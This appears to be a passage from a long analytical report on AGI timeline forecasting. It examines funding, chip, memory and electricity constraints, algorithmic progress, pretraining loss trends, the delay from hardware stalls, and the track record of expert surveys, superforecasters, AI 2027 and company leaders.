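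Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, then gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI might have become more useful to DeepMind in the weeks between the October report and the interview. Or it might already have been doing much of the work that kept progress steady, in which case it could be a major factor without causing any visible acceleration. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements rather than an executive's judgment. A forecaster who relies on Anthropic's data alone is assuming that the leading company's experience, rather than the industry's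 average, will determine when AGI first exists. That is reasonable for TED-AI, because only one company has to build it.

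## Checking whether investment, hardware and new methods will hold up

A no-slowdown forecast assumes that AI companies can keep raising money, buying chips, powering them and improving their methods. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, attributes recent progress to better hardware, more efficient algorithms, rising investment and new ways of training, and warns that any of these could stall. According to its 2025 figures, the computing power used for training grows 4 to 5 times a year and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12 to 15 times a year. A forecaster can check each input for signs of stalling and calculate how much later AGI would come if it stopped growing.

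### Money

AI companies are spending an estimated $800 billion a year on data centres (Horton, *AI is going to run out of power*, 2026). OpenAI, one of the largest developers, is still losing money. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Fortune put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

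A company in that position depends on investors, who became more nervous in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Yet two weeks later Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. Lower share prices make raising money more expensive, but they don't stop construction that companies have already paid for. Cancelled chip orders and smaller spending plans at the biggest buyers would be more direct signs that funding was failing.

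Customers seem to want more AI than companies can supply. Sevilla (2026) estimated for Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. That capacity is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while the underlying computing power rose 2.6-fold. A bust caused by empty data centres therefore looks unlikely for now. A bust could still happen if customers pay less than the service costs to provide, because heavier use would then increase the losses.

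Negele and colleagues report the view that a short timeline could still hold if an investment bubble burst, much as the internet went on to transform society after the dot-com crash. The comparison is reasonable for equipment and knowledge. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors would still own working chips and want to rent them out, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. The greatest harm would be to growth in computing power, because nobody would finance the next, larger set of data centres.

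A depression would do more damage than a crash confined to AI shares. Much of the money for AI comes from the largest technology companies' other businesses. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly €150 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2024. In a depression, advertising and software sales would fall too, leaving these companies less to invest just as outside investors withdrew. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that a severe depression derails transformative AGI by 2043 at only 5%. A depression that only delays AGI by a year or two is presumably more likely.

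### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI publishes two easily confused growth rates for computing power. The total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Both can be right because sales surged in 2023, when the existing stock was small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity must gradually slow towards that rate, even without a crisis.

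Electricity could slow it further. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, cites a projection that American AI data centres will need 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from 5 in 2025, which is growth of about 58% a year. At that rate, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035 and would use more electricity in a year than all American customers now buy. A forecast that relies on hardware growth until 2036 therefore can't simply assume that this rate will continue.

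Power equipment is also scarce. Buyers commonly wait more than five years for large gas turbines, and built-to-order high-voltage transformers have recently taken at least five. A transformer ordered in December 2026 may arrive at the end of 2031, so companies are now deciding how much power they will have in the early 2030s. Some projects are already late. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that builders had started work on only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data centre campuses planned for 2026.

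Some in the energy industry propose avoiding the grid by building private networks of solar panels and batteries. Horton agrees that this could work for a data centre of 100 megawatts, but not for one ten times as large, which would need the same scarce transformers. Her figures are for the United States. A company could build in a country with spare power, but it would still compete for much of the same equipment.

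Manufacturers of transformers and turbines could expand, but an earlier bust has made them cautious. American utilities and power companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand for new equipment collapsed. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff. A crash in AI spending could have a similar effect, and suppliers might refuse to expand for years after investors returned. The number of new transformer and turbine factories is therefore a better guide to computing power in the 2030s than the number of data centres announced.

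A shortage of electricity would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it, because newer chips do more work per watt. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency improves by a moderate 40% a year. If the electricity supply grew 58% a year, computing power would grow about 2.2-fold annually. If the supply didn't grow, computing power would still grow 1.4-fold annually as companies replaced old chips.

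Memory chips may run short sooner. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) quotes the market researcher IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. If AI's need for memory grows in step with chip sales, AI would need the other half within about nine months, leaving none for phones and computers. After that, AI could grow only as fast as manufacturers build memory factories or engineers find ways to use less memory.

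### Better algorithms

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a company can reach the same performance a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of them advanced the frontier, which is evidence that better algorithms matter more than larger training runs. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much, because AI is taking over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*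 (2026).

The claim comes from a company that believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it may not hold for the whole industry. Even if it does, hardware still matters. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss covers a longer period. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses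 correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

These figures bear on an old argument that pretraining had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the press declared scaling dead in late 2024, and that the disappointing GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm it. OpenAI's data partly support that view for this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. Pretraining began to improve again in 2026.

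Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

Commentators disagree about the cause. The commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up. gw thinks the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that it has little test data, which it drew from its own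 code.

The forecast depends on which of these explanations is right. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the rate since February, but more than three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right, the best guide is probably the average rate since GPT-4's release in March 2023. At that rate, roughly 0.04 a year, the drop would take a little under two years. All three dates fall well before 2036, so the dispute matters far more to someone who predicts AGI for 2027 than to someone estimating the chance within ten years.

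Pretraining loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much this omits by comparing models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on a broad index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, progress would continue at about half speed even if pretraining stopped improving.

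Pretraining can also improve without benchmarks showing it. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two broad indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR staff that might explain the gap, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in the loss trend is no reason to expect AGI seven times sooner.

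### Whether a breakthrough is still missing

Steady gains in efficiency might not be enough if present methods can't produce some ability that AGI requires. Critics most often mention learning on the job. An employee corrected in the first week can remember the correction for years, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. It carries lessons from one task to the next only through notes or other text that someone supplies. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this makes models much less useful than their test scores suggest, and that there is no obvious way to add such learning to them.

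Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 9% a year. At that rate, if nobody has found the method by December 2026, the probability of finding it within the next ten years is about 63%. Believing that AGI needs a breakthrough therefore lowers the ten-year probability but doesn't make it negligible. A forecaster who believes this also needs to estimate how often breakthroughs of that size occur.

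The other ability in doubt is reliable work on tasks that are hard to score. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In late 2025 Negele and colleagues found that models were consistently weak at work that depends on unwritten know-how or long planning. Their example was an Anthropic model that could do hours of a junior programmer's work but couldn't reliably run a small vending machine business. Models have improved since, but in Hong's late 2026 trial they still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

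In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that both companies gained from the same new method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. If so, a new method arrived just as the returns from pretraining had disappointed people, which gives some support to the expectation that another will follow. But each company sped up only once, and a trend that depends on occasional new methods will flatten if the next one is late.

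Forecasters can watch whether scores on checkable tasks keep rising while performance on judgment and on months-long projects stays the same. If that lasted a year or two, the case that a method is missing would be much stronger. The evidence from 2026 shows slower improvement on such work, but not a halt.

### Converting a stoppage into a delay

Suppose that hardware grows 3-fold a year, a round number for illustration, and that algorithms improve 6-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows 3 × 6 = 18-fold a year. If hardware stops growing for three years while algorithms continue as before, effective compute grows 6³ = 216-fold in that time, when it would have grown 18³ = 5,832-fold. It ends up 27 times too small. Once hardware growth resumes at its old rate, the time lost is

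delay = 3 × ln 3 ÷ ln 18 ≈ 1.1 years

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so hardware's share of total growth is ln 3 ÷ ln 18, or about 38%. A halt in hardware growth therefore delays progress by 38% of the halt's length. With the Centre for Future Generations' older figures of 4.5-fold growth for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms, hardware's share is 58% and the same halt causes a delay of 1.7 years. A hardware shortage causes less delay when more of the progress comes from algorithms.

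The formula applies if AGI would otherwise have arrived about two years or more after the halt began. If AGI would have arrived sooner, the delay is shorter. For example, if only one year of normal progress remained, algorithmic progress alone would take about 1.6 years to reach AGI, a delay of seven months.

The figure of 1.1 years is a lower bound because it assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when researchers get no new chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

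software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that labour, including the work done by AI, and research compute had both been tripling every year. Compute would then have supplied 45% of the growth in research effort. As new discoveries get harder, algorithms need that growth to keep improving 6-fold a year, and without it they would eventually fall behind by 45% of three years' progress:

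delay = 3 × (ln 3 + 0.45 × ln 6) ÷ ln 18 ≈ 2.0 years

The next table applies the same method to other three-year interruptions.

| What happens for three years | Delay if algorithms don't depend on hardware | Delay if compute supplies 45% of research growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Hardware stops growing | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
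| Algorithms stop improving | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Both stop | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

A moderate funding squeeze resembles the first row, and a severe bust resembles the second. A depression deep enough to also close research teams would approach the last. If AGI would otherwise arrive in mid-2035, the hardware halt delays it to the summer of 2036 in one column and to mid-2037 in the other. How much algorithms depend on hardware can therefore determine whether AGI arrives within the ten years.

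Evidence on the strength of that dependence is mixed. Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for the likely growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI itself accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration. If so, a halt would slow algorithmic progress badly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more optimistic, concluding that extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this refutes the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, but accepts that one could appear later.

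Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company triples its training compute in a year, from 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The older algorithms would have needed 10 × 10²⁵ to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the original scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the increase in compute. If the same were true of the 6-fold estimate, this effect alone would raise the delay from 1.1 years to about 1.6. Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

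The delay could also be shorter than the formula gives, because it leaves out two possibilities. A company short of new chips could move some of the chips serving its customers to its researchers, although it would lose revenue. Chip designers could keep working through a bust, so that hardware grew faster than before once money returned. A forecaster who expects either to matter should assume a shorter delay.

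### Which conditions must hold together

A data centre needs chips, memory and electricity to run, so the scarcest of the three limits how fast companies can add computing capacity. A company waiting for an electrical transformer, for example, can't make use of extra processors. Companies need money for all three and for researchers, so a depression could do more harm than any single shortage.

Algorithms and hardware can replace each other to some extent. If a power shortage cut hardware growth to 1.4-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 13-fold a year instead of 6-fold to keep effective compute on its path. That would be very hard for human researchers with few new chips, and whether AI systems could do it depends on the bottleneck that Tadepalli and Davidson disagree about. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can also partly replace each other, as Ivanov's comparison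 suggests. If a necessary method is missing, more effective compute can help only by helping researchers find it.

If each of the three conditions had an 80% chance of lasting until 2036, the chance of AGI by then wouldn't simply be the product of those chances, 51%. The conditions aren't independent, because one financial crash could end several of them at once, and most failures would delay AGI without preventing it. The conditions also don't have to last the full ten years if AGI arrives sooner. AGI in 2028 would need little electricity beyond what companies have already arranged, while AGI in 2035 would need either several hundred gigawatts that nobody has begun to build or algorithms good enough to do without them.

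## Weighing expert surveys and earlier forecasts by their record

Large panels of experts forecast AGI much later than models that extend current trends do. A reader who can't check every assumption about chips, algorithms and uplift might rely on a panel's median forecast instead. How much weight that median deserves depends on exactly which question the panelists answered and how well similar experts have forecast AI before.

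### What broad panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, defining it as an affordable commercial system that outperforms nearly all desk workers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people chosen for excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

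Multiplying each of the experts' figures by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years before 2039, the chance by the end of 2036 is about 16%. These products are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The question doesn't ask panelists to assume that research continues undisturbed, so a panelist who expects a war or a strict law has presumably allowed for it. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers might separate doubts about technology from doubts about politics, but the institute's post on the survey's highlights doesn't include them.

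Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above their median of 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. The AGI question also sets a strict price condition and covers every desk occupation. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the impact question nine months earlier, both groups had raised their estimates, superforecasters by about twice as much.

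In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and arguing about them in teams. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports median dates for "advanced AI" of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Advanced AI meant a single system that passes a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns an old Atari game quickly.

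Forecasters with strong records don't all agree on how soon AGI will arrive. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Less than three months after the tournament closed, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI as AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% of ability who can consult experts. The two definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a thirtyfold gap.

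Medians from surveys of AI specialists have moved in both directions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. In later surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median was 2061 in 2017, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s.

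### How wording changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between and within surveys comes from differences in the questions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the even-odds date for automating every task was 2047, but for automating every occupation it was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do every occupation too. Some people dispute this, perhaps because they think a job involves more than its separate tasks.

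The later date is also unstable. It moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year, a shift of 48 years, while the date for tasks moved 13. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and showing the range of individual answers instead of a single date. The combined date would fall between 2047 and 2116. Since nobody knows which wording gets more considered answers, quoting 2047 alone makes AI researchers look more certain and more optimistic than they were.

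Tournament forecasters were inconsistent too. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years". A forecast date also means little without its definition. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, but they gave a median chance of only 13% by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. These two answers are compatible, because a system could meet the four tests for advanced AI and still be unable to run a shop.

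LEAP's first report contained a less obvious mistake in reporting the answers to a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match when 2030 ended. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

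The share of votes a panelist predicts for a scenario isn't the probability they give it. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist would then predict a share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%, which is the average answer.

The criticism appeared in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal helped persuade the institute to reword its report. By early December 2025, the report said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability of one event, that more than half of the panel agrees. Answers to it still combine a panelist's view of AI with their view of how easily the other panelists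 will be convinced.

The same critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can unload a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the high starting point may have raised their answers. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can measure the effect without a second version of the question. Wording made a large difference in another of the institute's surveys. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

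### From overprediction to underprediction

Experts have predicted human-level AI too early since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, also lists a 1958 forecast by Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which actually took 39. Because the site collects only failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail. But its examples are a good reason not to accept a date merely because an eminent researcher is confident.

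In recent years the errors have mostly gone the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave the results AI achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Scores on the benchmarks tend to rise together, so the misses are closer to one large error than several separate ones.

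Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in 2025, reviewed a wider set of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. These are some of the comparisons:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
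|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
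| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more than the table shows. Even the optimistic superforecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. The quarter with the highest forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

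The forecast in the last row comes from an AI Impacts survey from December 2024. The median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. LEAP's forecast was better, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

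Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged low scores. On a test where AI improves at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score rising slowly near zero may soon rise fast.

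The spring 2026 panel had seen most of this progress, and its forecasts were still too slow on at least one measure. Its median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, which would happen around the end of February 2027 even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

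### Forecasters who came closer

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But the AI Futures Project notes that the same group underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

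These participants chose to take a survey on AI progress, and Epoch AI describes them as roughly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. They may understand AI better than LEAP's panelists, or they may have been optimists in a year when optimistic forecasts were more accurate. One year of results on a few related tests isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

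Simple counts of hits and misses are even harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, grades its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Getting about half right would be poor if the predictions were safe but excellent if they were bold, and readers can't tell which they were without probabilities. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, four unsettled and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong.

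### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely watched forecast of recent years, is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. It includes many figures that readers can check later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

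AI Futures Project has twice graded its AI 2027 scenario, which many readers considered wild. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to 70–90%. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication, would take 37 to 47 months. It would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029, at most a little more than a year late.

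In some respects, AI has advanced faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then, according to Todd. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They are assessing their own forecast, but they published its figures in advance, so anyone can check their assessment.

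Their forecasts of AGI have changed a good deal. The following table gives the median dates of two of them, from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later entries are for TED-AI, while some of the earlier ones are for looser milestones.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
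| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Later in 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier again, partly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

Several newspapers overstated the changes up to January 2026, describing them as a retreat from a prediction of AGI in 2027. They had compared the old mode with new medians, or with the result of a model run on Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median did move about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the forecast date was moving back faster than time was passing. But since 2021 his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, while Lifland's has moved about 25 years closer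 to it.

If forecasters make good use of evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 (the table omits a 2035 median from mid-2024). If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This suggests he reacted too slowly to early evidence of progress. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

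The two forecasters are also not independent. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 was partly due to an argument Lifland had helped develop. Colleagues should learn from one another, but their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

### Company leaders

By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Their companies gain investors and recruits if people believe this, but the executives also see unreleased models months before anyone else.

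Company leaders have a poor record on shorter forecasts if an exact deadline matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts misses for three of them. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90% of code by then. The ledger had settled only five forecasts by September 2026 and uses AI models to check some of its verdicts, so the count itself is weak evidence.

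Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's forecast fits this pattern fairly well, since by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people still steered most changes. Musk's forecast doesn't fit, because no system is yet smarter than every human in every respect.

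If the same correction held for longer forecasts, "within five years" of April 2025 would mean 5 to 15 years, or 2030 to 2040. Todd doesn't make this calculation, and a rule drawn from predictions about the next few months may not hold over a decade. But even with a generous allowance for exaggeration, much of the probability in the leaders' forecasts falls before the end of 2036.

A fourth miss in the ledger is a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. The forecast is counted as a miss based on employment, although Hinton's central claim was about what AI could do. A forecaster can be roughly right about a capability and badly wrong about its effect on jobs, or the reverse.

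### What near-term accuracy shows about AGI dates

Nobody has scored an AGI forecast with a date in the 2030s or later. People who predicted benchmarks well may deserve trust on AGI because they base both forecasts on the same view of how AI improves. If AI has for years improved faster than they expected, AGI should also arrive sooner than they expect. But their record on benchmarks may be a poor guide to AGI, because companies can train AI for anything a benchmark measures, while AGI also requires work that nobody has learned to score.

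A broader test gives some support to both sides. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. The gains were spread across many kinds of work, as one would expect if benchmarks reflect general ability. But the failure rate fell by only about a quarter in those 15 months, while METR's time horizons grew more than fourfold.

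Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach success rates of 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030 if the trend continues, where success means minimally sufficient work. LEAP's definition of AGI requires outperforming nine in ten professionals, so these rates are weak evidence of how far AI is from that standard. The data from Mertens and colleagues also end before the acceleration of 2026.

The speed of AI research will provide another test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024, a threefold speed-up. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is a step towards the outcome that both groups considered unlikely, though it covers one company rather than the whole field.

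Past forecasting errors may carry over to AGI. The next table shows how LEAP's spring 2026 forecast would change if panelists overestimated the time to AGI by a given factor. If the factor is 2, for example, the chance they gave for the next 21 years would apply to the next 10 or 11.

| How much the panel overestimated the time to AGI | Implied chance of LEAP's AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 16% |
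| 1.5 times | 24% |
| 2 times | 34% |
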